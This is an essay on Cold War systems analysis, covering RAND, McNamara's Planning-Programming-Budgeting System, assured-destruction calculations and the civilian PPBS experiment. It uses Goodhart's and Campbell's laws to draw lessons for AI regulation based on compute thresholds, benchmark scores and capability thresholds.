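# Lessons from Cold War Systems Analysis for Regulating AI by Metrics

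## What systems analysis was, and how AI rules use numbers

Systems analysis compares alternative ways to meet a goal by their costs and effects, using explicit models and numbers. Researchers developed it after the Second World War at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force. From 1961, the Pentagon used it to plan forces and budgets. Over the next decade, the US government applied the same style of management to civilian programs and, through large reporting systems, to parts of the war in Vietnam.

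Numbers now have a similar role in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Some laws attach duties to AI models above a certain size, and some companies promise stronger safeguards once a model shows dangerous skills in tests. Officials in both periods wanted to know something they could not measure directly, such as the strength of an army or the danger of a model, so they counted a substitute, called a proxy. Much of what went right or wrong in the 1960s depended on how good the proxies were and how officials used them.

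### From wartime research to the defense budget

Systems analysis grew out of operations research, the wartime practice of putting scientists to work on military operations. *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), a RAND guide for people who commission and use such studies, lists typical early questions: how to confuse enemy radar, how to search for submarines, and how to place destroyers around a convoy. *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, a history of RAND by Prasad and Schneider, describes a case from the Pacific in which civilian scientists advised the Army Air Force to strip the armor from its B-29 bombers. Doctrine held that the Japanese would shoot down unprotected planes, but the lighter bombers flew faster and more of them came home. In a problem like this, everyone agreed on what "better" meant, and the next missions tested the advice.

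General Henry Arnold, who had led the wartime air force, wanted to keep this talent together after 1945, and Project RAND began with $10 million of unspent war funds. Its analysts soon turned to weapons that did not exist yet. Quade and Boucher trace the name "systems analysis" to the first postwar studies, which compared weapon systems for development. Development took years, so the analysts could no longer count on known inputs or clear objectives.

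RAND's first large attempt at systems analysis failed. It compared some 400,000 configurations of bombs and bombers to find the plan that would do the most damage to the Soviet Union at the least cost. War planners found little use for the result, and Prasad and Schneider blame the analysts' narrow choice of what to optimize. A 1954 study under Albert Wohlstetter, on where the United States should keep its bombers, did far better. It found that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers on their overseas bases, leaving the United States unable to threaten retaliation. Wohlstetter's team recommended dispersed bases at home. The bomber command resisted, but the Defense Secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the advice.

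The economist Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics division, gave the approach its general form in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (Hitch and McKean, 1960). The book treated military planning as the allocation of scarce resources at three levels: how much the nation has, what share goes to security, and how efficiently the defense departments use that share. In *Resource Allocation and Defense Planning in Retrospect and Prospect*, Wolf (1979) found omissions in the book but thought it had stood up remarkably well.

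Roland McKean, Hitch's co-author, applied this to the defense budget. In *Evaluating Alternative Expenditure Programs*, McKean (1961) argued against fixing spending only by what the country would pay or only by what the services needed, because budget decisions have to weigh what the money buys against the cost. The existing budget didn't show what the money bought. The 1958 estimates, for example, listed $3.84 billion for Air Force "military personnel," which combined nuclear bomber crews with everyone else in uniform. McKean proposed grouping spending by mission across the services, with nuclear striking forces under one heading and forces for limited wars under another. Hitch took ideas of this kind to the Pentagon in 1961, when Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense.

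### The basic move

In his lecture *The Uses of Economics*, Hitch (1960) described the procedure as listing the alternatives, estimating the utilities and costs of each, and choosing the one with the greatest excess of utilities over costs. Economists tend to find this too obvious to mention, but Hitch had learned from twenty years among engineers, civil servants and politicians that other people do not. Many thought that cost should not matter when national security was at stake, or considered it only to check whether the country could afford something. For an economist, the cost of a choice is whatever else the same resources could have done, so it belongs in the comparison from the start.

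Quade and Boucher break systems analysis into five elements: an objective, the alternatives, their costs, a model that estimates each alternative's consequences, and a criterion, which is a rule for ranking the alternatives.

Suppose a county wants fewer people to die of cardiac arrest. Its analysts cannot forecast deaths from a staffing plan, so they use a proxy, the share of emergency calls that an ambulance reaches within eight minutes. The share is now 70 percent and the county wants 90. It could build two ambulance stations for $12 million over five years, or park extra crews at the roadside for $9 million. A computer model of calls and traffic gives 92 percent for the stations and 90 percent for the roadside crews.

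The criterion "the cheapest plan that reaches 90 percent" selects the roadside crews. If snow lowers the estimates to 90 percent for the stations and 80 percent for the crews, "the cheapest plan that reaches 90 percent in every season" selects the stations. A third rule, the most improvement per dollar, leads to the worst choice, though it sounds more rigorous than the other two. The stations add about 1.8 percentage points per million dollars and the crews about 2.2. One extra ambulance that costs $1 million and adds 5 points ranks above both, but it leaves the county at 75 percent.

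Apart from the snow, the estimates were the same under the first rule and the third. Hitch had worried about the choice of criterion since the early 1950s. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (Hitch, 1953), he complained that analysts commonly adopted "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind", and warned that calculating with the wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question.

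In RAND's own guide to systems analysis, Quade and Boucher acknowledge the method's limits. They arrange its applications on a scale from managing daily operations, such as the stock in a parts depot, through tactics and weapon design to national policy. The higher the level, the less able analysis is to produce firm recommendations. A depot manager knows what "more efficient" means, but officials setting national policy may disagree about the objective itself, an enemy reacts to whatever they choose, and nobody can run a test. Quade and Boucher also concede that measures of effectiveness often fail to measure how far a plan attains its objective. They wanted analysis to aid judgment, and they thought people were mistaken to believe that calculations alone were settling defense decisions.

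### Four uses of a number

The ambulance figure has so far served only to help the county choose a plan. The same figure could do other jobs:

- Information for a decision. The county board reads the estimate next to the costs, the snow figures and the views of the crews, and then makes up its mind.
- A trigger. A state law requires any county below 85 percent to hire more crews. The 85 percent line is a threshold, a value at which a different rule or action applies. It is a trigger because crossing it brings about the duty by itself, whatever anyone thinks of the county's reasons.
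- A target. The ambulance managers earn a bonus for every point above 80.
- Public justification. The county prints "92 percent within eight minutes" in a leaflet to show taxpayers that it spent their money well.

One number can do several of these jobs at once, and its job can change without anyone deciding to change it. The job matters because it determines who gains from moving the number. A board that only wants to choose a good plan has no reason to prefer a high estimate to an accurate one. Managers whose bonus depends on the number do have a reason, and they also control the records. They might log an ambulance as arrived when it turns into the street, or send crews to easy calls first. A trigger creates the same temptation for everyone near the threshold, so a rule meant as a neutral cutoff can become a target. Officials who use a number to justify their decisions in public also have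 something to lose if it falls.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists described this problem in the 1970s, from different evidence.

In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, called the experience that followed troublesome and at times unhappy in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). Central banks in several countries were then choosing a measure of the money supply as a target, because it had moved steadily with national income and so with inflation. According to a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and in most countries the relationship broke down worst for the measure the central bank had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart half-jokingly proposed a law that a regularity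 in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control.

*Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes a harsher version, in which the regularity "will collapse". The milder version is easier to defend, and under it some measures may survive.

Goodhart's law does not require anyone to cheat. Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a statistical relationship reflects how people behaved under the policy of the time, and a new policy can change that behavior. In Steele's example, a government notices a link between sales of wedding rings and births a year or so later, so it restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples then marry without rings or have children without marrying, so the link disappears and the restriction does not reduce births.

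*Goodhart's law* adds that authorities often want to show that they met the targets they set. They may therefore overlook manipulation by the people they regulate, because the manipulated figures let them claim success too.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programs, was more concerned with corruption. Campbell's law holds that the more officials use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

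Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but some of the anecdotes are good. In Texarkana, schools hired contractors to teach struggling pupils and paid them by the gains in achievement test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. In Chicago, people trusted the census more than the vote counts, even though the vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought this was because jobs, money and power had long depended on the votes, while until recently almost nothing had depended on the census.

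A small model shows how the first kind of damage arises. Let a score be *S* = *T* + *P*, where *T* is the true property that the test should measure and *P* is preparation that helps only on this test. Suppose that *P* points of preparation take *cP*²/2 units of effort, so that each further point takes more effort than the last, and that each point of score is worth *w* units of effort to the candidate. The candidate prepares until the next point takes as much effort as it is worth, at *P* = *w*/*c*. If *c* falls to a fifth of its former value, everyone prepares five times as much.

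| Candidate | True property *T* | Value of a point *w* | Score when *c* = 1 | Score when *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1 | 81 | 85 |
| B | 70 | 2 | 72 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 7 | 67 | 95 |
| D | 50 | 8 | 58 | 90 |

When preparation is hard, the scores rank the candidates correctly, and the correlation between score and true property is 0.99. When preparation is easy, the order becomes C, D, A, B and the correlation falls to −0.6, although the candidates have become better or worse only at the test. As *c* falls further, *w*/*c* becomes much larger than *T*, and the test ends up ranking the candidates by how much they want the points.

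A threshold also fails here, because a pass mark of 75 admits only A in the first case and all four in the second. It would fail even if every candidate were equally eager. Equal preparation raises all the scores together, which preserves the ranking, but eventually everyone passes a fixed mark. When a high score brings a burden, as when a dangerous ability triggers expensive safeguards, *w* is negative and preparation means keeping the score down.

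The model is crude. In practice, preparation often teaches something, so part of *P* belongs in *T*. The model also leaves out Campbell's second kind of damage, which would appear as a fall in *T* when teachers or managers spend time on the test instead of the real work. But it identifies what to look for in any particular case: how easily people can change the number without changing what it stands for, and how much they gain by doing so.

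### Where numbers enter AI governance

AI governance today relies mainly on three kinds of number: training compute thresholds, benchmark scores and capability thresholds. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Laws in the European Union and California use compute thresholds as triggers, placing legal duties on developers whose models exceed them. Benchmark scores are results on fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Buyers, researchers and officials use them as information, and developers publish them as justification. They are also targets, because sales and reputation follow the scores, whether or not they measure what their names suggest. Capability thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies state which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards. They look like triggers, but the company that must pay for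 the safeguards usually also judges whether its model has crossed the threshold.

The 1960s provide cases of all four uses, with decades of documents and argument about how each turned out. Campbell noticed that some heavily used indicators, such as the American cost-of-living index, seemed fairly resistant to corruption, and he thought someone should find out why. We can likewise ask which uses of numbers failed during the whole period, which worked, and why.

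## Systems analysis in McNamara's Pentagon, 1961 to 1968

In 1944 Lieutenant General Joseph McNarney told a House committee that the Army and the Navy sent Congress separate budgets, each listing what the service felt it must have, and that no single agency coordinated them. Lofgren, in *A History of Thought in Defense Acquisition* (2017), recounts the testimony as part of the campaign for one defense department. Congress created a Secretary of Defense three years later, but McNarney's complaint was still largely true when McNamara took the job in 1961. The Secretary gave each service a share of the money, and each service spent its share on its own priorities, one year at a time. The Air Force planned bombers and the Navy planned missile submarines for much the same targets, and neither service had to compare the two. A new weapon could enter the budget with a small first payment, even though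 the large costs would come later.

### The new machinery

Hitch, now the Pentagon's comptroller, regrouped the budget by purpose, much as McKean had proposed. One category covered all the forces for nuclear retaliation, including the Air Force's bombers and silo-based Minuteman missiles and the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missiles. Other categories covered forces for conventional war, or air and sea transport. A five-year program listed the approved forces in each category with their costs for every year, so that a low first-year cost appeared next to the costs that would follow. This was the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System, or PPBS. Congress still voted money under the old headings, such as personnel and procurement, and Hitch's staff translated between the two.

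A small group under Alain Enthoven, an economist from RAND, did the analysis. The group began inside Hitch's office and in 1965 became a separate Office of Systems Analysis, with Enthoven as an assistant secretary. It mainly produced draft memoranda to the president, each covering one part of the forces. An early example, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, gives the recommended nuclear forces for 1963 to 1967 and their costs, then the general basis for the totals, then the reasons for each weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the services commented on the drafts before McNamara decided.

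McNamara often decided against the Joint Chiefs. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that set out nuclear forces for the 1968 budget, he refused their request for decoys and similar aids for Polaris missiles, which would have cost $333 million over five years. He also proposed fewer crews per bomber and fewer bombers on alert, as part of a package that would save about $1 billion.

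The same memorandum illustrates the problem of criteria that Hitch had worried about. Over ten years, a thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million on a Minuteman II and $14.2 million on a Polaris. Minuteman was cheaper by this measure, but a retaliatory force has to survive the first attack. Per thousand pounds of payload that would still work after a heavy Soviet strike, Minuteman cost $62 million and Polaris $31.8 million.

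Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith defended the system in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The Stanford Graduate School of Business, in its description of the book, lists the six ideas behind PPBS:

1. Explicit criteria of the national interest should decide, instead of compromises among institutions.
2. Officials should consider needs and costs together.
3. For major decisions, they should choose among explicit, balanced and feasible alternatives.
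4. The Secretary should have an active analytic staff to supply data and an unbiased view.
5. A plan covering forces and money over several years should show where present decisions lead.
6. Major decisions should rest on open and explicit analysis, available to all parties.

### Assured destruction: from a curve to a threshold

The most famous number from this system was a proxy for how well the United States deterred a Soviet nuclear attack. Nobody can measure deterrence, so McNamara's analysts used the damage that American forces could still do to the Soviet Union after absorbing a surprise attack. They called this capability "assured destruction."

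In December 1964 McNamara explained the calculation to President Johnson in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. The first three columns below come from his damage table, which assumes one-megaton warheads, a Soviet population of 240 million and few fallout shelters. The last two columns divide each increase in damage by the number of warheads added.

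| Warheads delivered | Population killed (%) | Industry destroyed (%) | Population: points gained per 100 added warheads | Industry: points gained per 100 added warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 50 | 11 | 50 |
| 200 | 19 | 65 | 8 | 15 |
| 400 | 28 | 74 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 800 | 39 | 77 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,200 | 45 | 79 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1,600 | 49 | 80 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The returns diminish because the attacker runs out of big cities. The hundred largest Soviet cities held 24 percent of the population and 64 percent of industrial capacity. The next hundred added only 6 percentage points of population and 9 of industrial capacity. Beyond about 850 warheads, each additional one would fall on a town of fewer than 20,000 people.

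McNamara put the required destruction at about a quarter of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. He admitted that the question of how much destruction was needed "cannot be answered precisely" and offered these figures as a reasonable assumption. By interpolation from the table, roughly 330 delivered warheads would meet both requirements.

The industry curve bends sharply somewhere between 200 and 400 warheads, but the population curve flattens steadily, with no break at 25 percent. The 25 percent threshold marks a region where adding damage still takes fairly few extra warheads but soon will take many more. Enthoven and Smith openly gave diminishing returns as the main reason for stopping at 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines.

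McNamara also changed the threshold. A year earlier, he had asked for 30 percent of the population and half of industry, according to budget director Kermit Gordon's 1963 *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*. On the 1964 table, destroying 30 percent of the population takes about 470 warheads instead of 330. By 1968 he was telling Congress that a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry would be enough. These revisions make more sense as different points chosen on the same curve than as responses to evidence that what frightened Soviet leaders had changed.

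### How the threshold limited the forces

A delivered warhead is not the same as a missile in the inventory. Some missiles are not ready, some die in their silos, some malfunction and defenses stop others. With one warhead per missile, the number delivered is

*D* = *N* × *a* × *s* × *r* × *p*,

where *N* is the number of missiles, *a* the share on alert, *s* the share of those that survive the first strike, *r* their reliability and *p* the share that penetrates the defenses. Suppose that all four factors are 0.9. Then 330 delivered warheads require about 500 missiles. At 0.8 they require about 800. Modest pessimism, applied four times, adds 60 percent to the force.

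Gordon's memorandum shows how much room for judgment this left. It reproduces McNamara's estimates for 1969, which counted bombers and submarines as well as Minuteman. The United States would meet the 1963 criterion with no Minuteman missiles under "expected" factors, but would need about 1,000 under "pessimistic" ones. The criterion alone therefore could not determine how many to buy, and the choice of assumptions mattered far more than a five-point change in the criterion's population percentage.

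The criterion did shift the burden of proof. Once the forces could do the required damage, anyone who wanted more had to justify it on other grounds, mainly "damage limiting," which meant reducing the harm to Americans if war came. McNamara argued that the costs of damage limiting rose quickly and that the Soviets could offset American defenses by building more missiles, probably for less money.

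In 1964 the undecided proposals included 200 more Minuteman missiles for $1.3 billion and a new Air Force bomber called AMSA for $8.9 to $11.5 billion. The country already had far more than it needed for assured destruction. McNamara calculated that the missiles already authorized could survive a Soviet strike and then kill 105 million people and destroy about 78 percent of industry. The existing bombers would add 10 to 15 million deaths.

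The Department of Defense's memorandum then asks whether bombers might do the job more cheaply than missiles. Each force in this comparison must by itself cover 150 Soviet cities, with a quarter of the population and two-thirds of industry:

| Force | Five-year cost against existing Soviet defenses | Five-year cost against improved Soviet defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman missiles | $2.6 billion | $4.5 billion |
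| Polaris missiles | $4.0 billion | $6.2 billion |
| B-52 bombers with new short-range missiles | $1.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| AMSA bombers | $6.0–7.2 billion | $16–18 billion |

This is systems analysis at its most useful. The ranking of the first three forces depends on what the Soviets build, but AMSA comes last in both columns by a wide margin. A criterion of 20 or 30 percent would probably give the same result. The comparison favored existing weapons because it left out money already spent on them but counted all of AMSA's development costs. That is the correct way to count when deciding what to buy next, though a period longer than five years would have made a new aircraft look better. The Air Force continued the project, which eventually became the B-1.

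The threshold could also justify deeper cuts than McNamara wanted. Gordon used McNamara's table to argue for slowing the Minuteman program, which would save $571 million in the 1965 budget. Going from 950 missiles to 1,400 raised estimated Soviet deaths by only three or four percentage points, whichever set of factors he used. He also listed three arguments against slowing it. Only one, the uncertainty of the estimates, concerned deterrence. The others were the agreement that McNamara had already reached with most of the Chiefs and the difficulty of selling Congress a budget with no further nuclear buildup.

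### What the number left out

The damage table rests on population maps and weapons effects, but the step from damage to deterrence rests on an assumption that no one could test unless deterrence failed. People who agree on the damage estimates can therefore still disagree widely about how many warheads are needed. A critique posted by Brookings (2012) objects that the method lets people answer "how much is enough" with "apparent mathematical precision," and that a generation of officials learned to think this way. One of its examples is the view that a hundred American warheads would be enough against Russia or China. McNamara's table gives 11 percent of the population for a hundred one-megaton warheads, less than half the level he asked for in 1964.

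The number was also a rule for deciding how large the forces should be, not how to use them in a war. McNamara told Johnson that firing everything at cities would be a poor use of the weapons, because destroying Soviet forces before their launch might save American lives. How many lives it saved would depend on when the Soviets attacked American cities, which the criterion did not cover. It also did not cover the uses of bombers in a crisis or a conventional war. McNamara granted that arguments based on such uses had some merit, but he would not buy a bomber force for those reasons alone.

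The Soviet Union could also change the conditions. Nationwide fallout shelters there would have raised the number of delivered warheads required from about 330 to about 560. Intelligence estimates changed too. The intelligence agencies had recently forecast 514 to 582 Soviet long-range missile launchers in fiscal 1968, but in the memorandum for the 1968 budget, McNamara expected 600 to 700. He also recognized that Soviet planners might see American forces as preparation for a first strike and protect their own missiles in response.

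McNamara wrote in 1964 that analysis could focus the issue, but that "no mechanical rule" could replace judgment about how far to hedge. In the terms used for the ambulance figures, assured destruction was information for a decision and, increasingly, a public justification for it, but never quite a trigger. It had an advantage over many management statistics, because no Air Force commander could raise his budget by reporting Soviet cities as larger or smaller than they were. The services did dispute the planning factors, but they had to do so with arguments that the Secretary's staff could follow.

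### Two aircraft

Critics of McNamara's methods usually point to the F-111 and the C-5A.

The F-111 began as the TFX, for "tactical fighter, experimental." In 1961 the Air Force wanted a long-range strike aircraft that could fly fast at low altitude. The Navy wanted an interceptor that could circle for hours to protect the fleet and then land on a carrier. McNamara ordered the two services to share one aircraft, expecting to save about $1 billion. The military evaluators preferred Boeing's design, but in 1962 he chose General Dynamics, partly because its two versions had more parts in common.

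The Navy version was too heavy for comfortable use on carriers, and Congress refused to pay for its production in 1968, after the manufacturers had built seven. The Pentagon had planned more than 1,700 aircraft of all versions, but General Dynamics and its partner Grumman built 563. The Air Force eventually got a capable bomber, but the Navy had to start again.

Shared parts were a proxy for savings, and they became a poor one once the two missions required different designs. Lofgren reports that James Forrestal, then the Navy's second-ranking civilian, told Congress in 1944 that friendly competition between the services in types of aircraft had been wise, and credited it with giving the Navy dive bombers. Consolidation removes visible duplication, but it also reduces initiative, and that loss does not appear in any account.

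It is hard to blame this on an excess of systems analysis. Enthoven's separate office did not exist yet, and the choice of contractor went against several of the six ideas. When the Comptroller General, who audits spending for Congress, asked for the cost studies behind McNamara's decision, he learned that McNamara had relied on his own judgment and had no independent written estimate. Centralization is easier to blame, because it let a Secretary overrule the services even without a good calculation to support his decision.

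The C-5A, a giant transport aircraft, was more clearly a failure of management by numbers. Contractors often bid low to win a development contract and raised their prices later, when the government had no other supplier. Under Total Package Procurement, companies bid on development and production together and made promises on price, schedule and performance while they still had competitors. Lockheed won the C-5A contract in 1965.

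The Air Force expected 120 aircraft for about $3.4 billion. In 1968 Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost analyst, told Congress that the program could run about $2 billion over. The Air Force bought 81 aircraft, and Lockheed accepted a $200 million loss in a settlement. The contract made things worse in two ways. A repricing formula raised the price of the second batch if the first cost too much, so Lockheed had less incentive to control costs on the first. Lockheed also took metal out of the wings to meet the weight guaranteed in the contract. The wings cracked early, and the Air Force later spent about $1.5 billion on new ones.

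The contract's designers treated the cost of an unbuilt aircraft as if it were known. A fixed price added pressure to meet that estimate but did not make it more accurate. David Packard, who became Deputy Secretary of Defense in 1969, abandoned the approach for major weapons.

### The objections and the reply

Many officers resented the analysts personally. General Thomas White, a former Air Force chief of staff, wrote in 1963 that he was apprehensive of the "pipe-smoking, tree-full-of-owls type" of defense intellectual. The insult reflected a serious claim that people who had never commanded anything were discounting knowledge that does not fit into a cost comparison, such as how crews behave under fire or how often equipment breaks down far from its depot.

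Members of Congress had their own reason to object, because they had less to choose between as McNamara tightened his control over the alternatives and the numbers. Under the old system they could hear a service chief's case for a weapon and fund it. In 1962 the House Armed Services Committee tried to direct McNamara to spend $491 million on the RS-70, a bomber he did not want, and softened the wording only after President Kennedy took its chairman for a walk in the White House garden.

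Others suspected that the analysis was advocacy. The Office of Systems Analysis worked for McNamara, whose decisions it evaluated, and it could pick the assumptions. In 1966 the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, quoted by Lofgren, asked who was to blame "if the economic tail wags the political dog." He put part of the blame on how little resistance the economists had met.

Enthoven and Smith replied that a Secretary without his own analysts would receive a bargain among services that each wanted a larger share of the budget, not the pure military judgment the critics imagined. They valued military experience, but thought it offered little guidance on questions such as how many missiles were needed to deter a nuclear war, since no officer had ever fought one. On the charge of advocacy, they argued that an explicit calculation at least gives opponents something to attack. The services soon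 hired analysts and produced better numbers.

I find this convincing on the first two points and less so on the third.

The memoranda were secret, so "all parties" meant parties inside the executive branch. The damage table for the 1968 budget is still classified. The process did leave those parties room to argue. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966) records that McNamara and the Chiefs had settled all but five major issues and took those five, including missile defense and the new bomber, to Johnson in person. The analysts had much less influence on the war in Vietnam, although they disputed the military's statistics.

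### Why the Pentagon kept it

Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's first Secretary of Defense, changed who proposed programs first. From 1969 he gave the services budget ceilings and let them draft their own programs, which the analysts then reviewed. The draft presidential memoranda disappeared, but the Pentagon kept the program categories, the five-year plan and a central analytic staff, which was renamed several times. PPBS did not last in the civilian agencies, which President Johnson had told to adopt it in 1965.

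Laird's version survived because it removed much of what the services hated and kept what any Secretary needs, which is a way to add up the future costs of current commitments and compare programs across services. It also helped that the Pentagon had forces and equipment it could count, and that the services by then had analysts whose work depended on the process. In 2003 the department added "execution" to the name, making it PPBE.

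The most thorough recent review is the Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024), which drew on more than 400 interviews. The commissioners credited PPBE with bringing analysis to budget decisions, giving many people a voice and making leaders consider costs over several years. Their most consistent complaint was that it was slow. Guidance from senior leaders often arrived late and reflected consensus more than choice, and the central analytic offices lacked the staff and tools to support so many decisions. Congress added to the delay by passing budgets late, because the stopgap laws used in the meantime generally forbid new programs.

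The commission found that budgets still reach Congress organized by type of appropriation and by service, which makes them hard to connect to strategy. This problem would have been familiar to McKean. The commission proposed organizing budgets by capability, within a new Defense Resourcing System that would replace PPBE. The commission took several of its principles directly from Enthoven and Smith's six.

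Some of the PPBE Reform Commission's 28 recommendations need only the Pentagon's consent, while others need Congress to act. The Congressional Research Service's *PPBE Reform Commission Final Report Recommendations* (2024) notes that the legislators who write the defense spending bill urged caution about relaxing financial controls because the department's accounts still could not pass an audit.

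The changes since then have mostly concerned flexibility. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 ordered a team to oversee the reforms, according to *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform*, a web page of the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name). A first implementation plan followed in January 2025, with 11 initiatives under its first objective, including stronger analysis behind the planning guidance and fewer separate budget lines (ExecutiveGov, 2025).

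In July 2025 the Department of Defense asked Congress for two years, instead of one, to spend 5 percent of operating funds (*Activities and Proposals in Support of Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform*, 2025). It also asked to raise the limits on how much money officials can move between programs without prior approval, from $15 million to $40 million for procurement. That year, in *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a new board to match money to a ranked list of military problems. The board's task is close to what McNamara wanted from program budgeting, though it starts from operational problems instead of categories of forces.

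In September 2026 the Pentagon launched another team to find waste and shift spending. Federal News Network's *Pentagon launches team to find waste, shift spending* (2026) reports that officials hope to make the team permanent by placing it inside the bureaucracy it is supposed to reform. In October, AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) argued that this bureaucracy has historically resisted sustained change because its incentives favor continuity over experiment.

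## PPBS in the civilian agencies, 1965 to 1971

On August 25, 1965, President Johnson announced that he would extend the Pentagon's budgeting system to the rest of the government, an experiment that ended six years later. He promised that the system would help agencies work faster, better and more cheaply, give them more accurate information, and make their decisions as up to date as the space program. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later reviewed this experiment and several like it. GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (1997) describes the mid-1960s as a confident time, when the economy had grown by more than 5 percent a year since 1961, inflation was just over 1 percent, and the Pentagon's system looked like a clear improvement on earlier budgeting.

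### What agencies had to produce

The Bureau of the Budget, which prepared the president's budget, sent instructions on October 12. It required 22 departments and agencies to take part and encouraged 17 smaller ones to join. Each agency had 10 days to name an official in charge and another 20 to choose tentative program categories. The finished program structure was due on February 1, 1966, less than six months after Johnson's announcement.

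A program structure sorted everything an agency did by purpose. Categories covered broad missions, subcategories covered narrower objectives, and elements were the specific goods or services that served those objectives. In GAO's example, secondary education could be a category, with college preparation and vocational training as subcategories and facilities, books and teachers as elements. The example also shows, probably by accident, how hard it was to build such a structure. Books and teachers are inputs, but elements were supposed to be what an agency produced. A true list of products would have to include something like "graduates with a trade," which someone would have to count.

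On top of this structure, agencies had to write:

- A Program and Financial Plan, covering several years. It stated what each program would accomplish, in numbers other than dollars, and compared this with the total need.
- Program Memoranda, which recommended programs, compared their costs and effectiveness with those of the alternatives, and disclosed the assumptions behind the comparison.
- Special Studies of particular questions, which agency heads or the Bureau could request and analysts could also start themselves.

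The memoranda and studies informed the Bureau's spring review, when agencies made their first estimates for the next budget. The plans were used in the fall, when agencies wrote their formal requests. Harry Havens, who spent ten years at the Bureau and its successor, describes the intended sequence in *Looking Back at PPBS* (1977). Officials would make the real decisions using the five-year plan and a set of issue papers on the main policy alternatives. Staff would then translate the plan's first year into the accounts of the ordinary budget and send the result to Congress.

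The Bureau of the Budget said in its 1965 instructions that PPBS by itself would not change the form of appropriation requests to Congress or of the annual submissions that agencies already sent to the Bureau. Every agency therefore prepared PPBS documents in addition to its usual budget papers, but needed only the usual papers to get its money.

In November 1966 Johnson complained to his cabinet that too many agencies had been slow to set up the system and that top managers were not using it to make decisions. He urged agency heads to take part personally. Two years into the effort, some agencies still told Congress that they were at the beginning or would need several more years to get notable results.

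### Upward Bound and the missing comparison

Upward Bound was a federal program meant to raise the skills and motivation of high school students from low-income families. Under PPBS, officials had to work out what it achieved for its cost. They could easily count the students, but the program's purpose was to change how well those students did, and GAO reports that officials had no way to separate its effect from everything else that might affect a student's success.

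Some invented figures show how much depended on this. Suppose the program costs $2,000 per student, and 60 percent of its students go to college, compared with 35 percent of other poor students at the same schools. The cost of each additional college student is

*C* / (*p*₁ − *p*₀),

where *C* is the cost per participant, *p*₁ is the share of participants who go to college, and *p*₀ is the share of those same participants who would have gone without the program. If the other students are a good guide to *p*₀, the cost is $2,000 / 0.25, or $8,000. But perhaps teachers recommended their keenest pupils, half of whom would have gone to college anyway. Then the cost is $2,000 / 0.10, or $20,000. A scholarship fund that spends $12,000 for each additional college student is a worse buy than Upward Bound in the first case and a better one in the second.

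The program's own files would contain *C* and *p*₁ but not *p*₀, because nobody can observe what the participants would have done without the program. Officials could have estimated *p*₀ by choosing participants by lottery and tracking the applicants who weren't selected, but such a study takes years, and they had to prepare a budget every year. They also had no model for predicting what teenagers would do that was comparable to the ones McNamara's analysts used to calculate the damage from a warhead.

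Many programs were worse off than Upward Bound, because officials in Washington couldn't get even the simple counts. The government was paying for more and more services through grants to states, cities and private bodies. In a 1969 survey, GAO found that agencies often had no output figures for this work because federal control over the recipients was "rather loose and intermittent." Other agencies doubted that the method applied to them at all. Some officials argued, for example, that systems analysis could not settle decisions in foreign affairs.

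Agencies tended to fall back on measuring their own activity, which they could count. The number of students enrolled in a program, for example, is a proxy for the good it does them. That number is useful to a manager who has to hire tutors, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the next million dollars should go to tutoring or to scholarships, which was the sort of decision PPBS was for.

### Two sets of books

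Congress voted money to accounts, and an account might represent a program, an office or a type of expense. The new program structures cut across these accounts. In July 1967 the Bureau told agencies to supply a "crosswalk," a table that reconciled the two. An invented training agency might have produced this one, in millions of dollars:

| | Salaries account | Grants account | Construction account | Program total |
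|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth training | 12 | 40 | 8 | 60 |
| Adult training | 18 | 60 | 2 | 80 |
| Account total | 30 | 100 | 10 | 140 |

Reading the table from left to right, an official who has decided to spend $60 million on youth training can see which accounts the money must come from. The table is much less helpful after Congress has acted. If Congress cuts salaries by $6 million, to $24 million, the agency can take the whole cut from youth training, which then loses half of its staff money, or from adult training, which loses a third. Congress has not chosen between the programs, and the crosswalk does not show which one it would have preferred to cut. Even the original split of $12 million and $18 million may be little more than a guess if the same employees work on both programs.

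At first the Bureau expected the budget to adapt to the new system, and wrote in its guidance that it might in time be desirable to bring the budget's list of activities "into line with the program structure." By 1968 it was conceding that keeping both structures was confusing and burdensome. It asked agencies to consider changing their program structures to fit the appropriations, even though the program structures were supposed to show spending by purpose, which the appropriation accounts had hidden.

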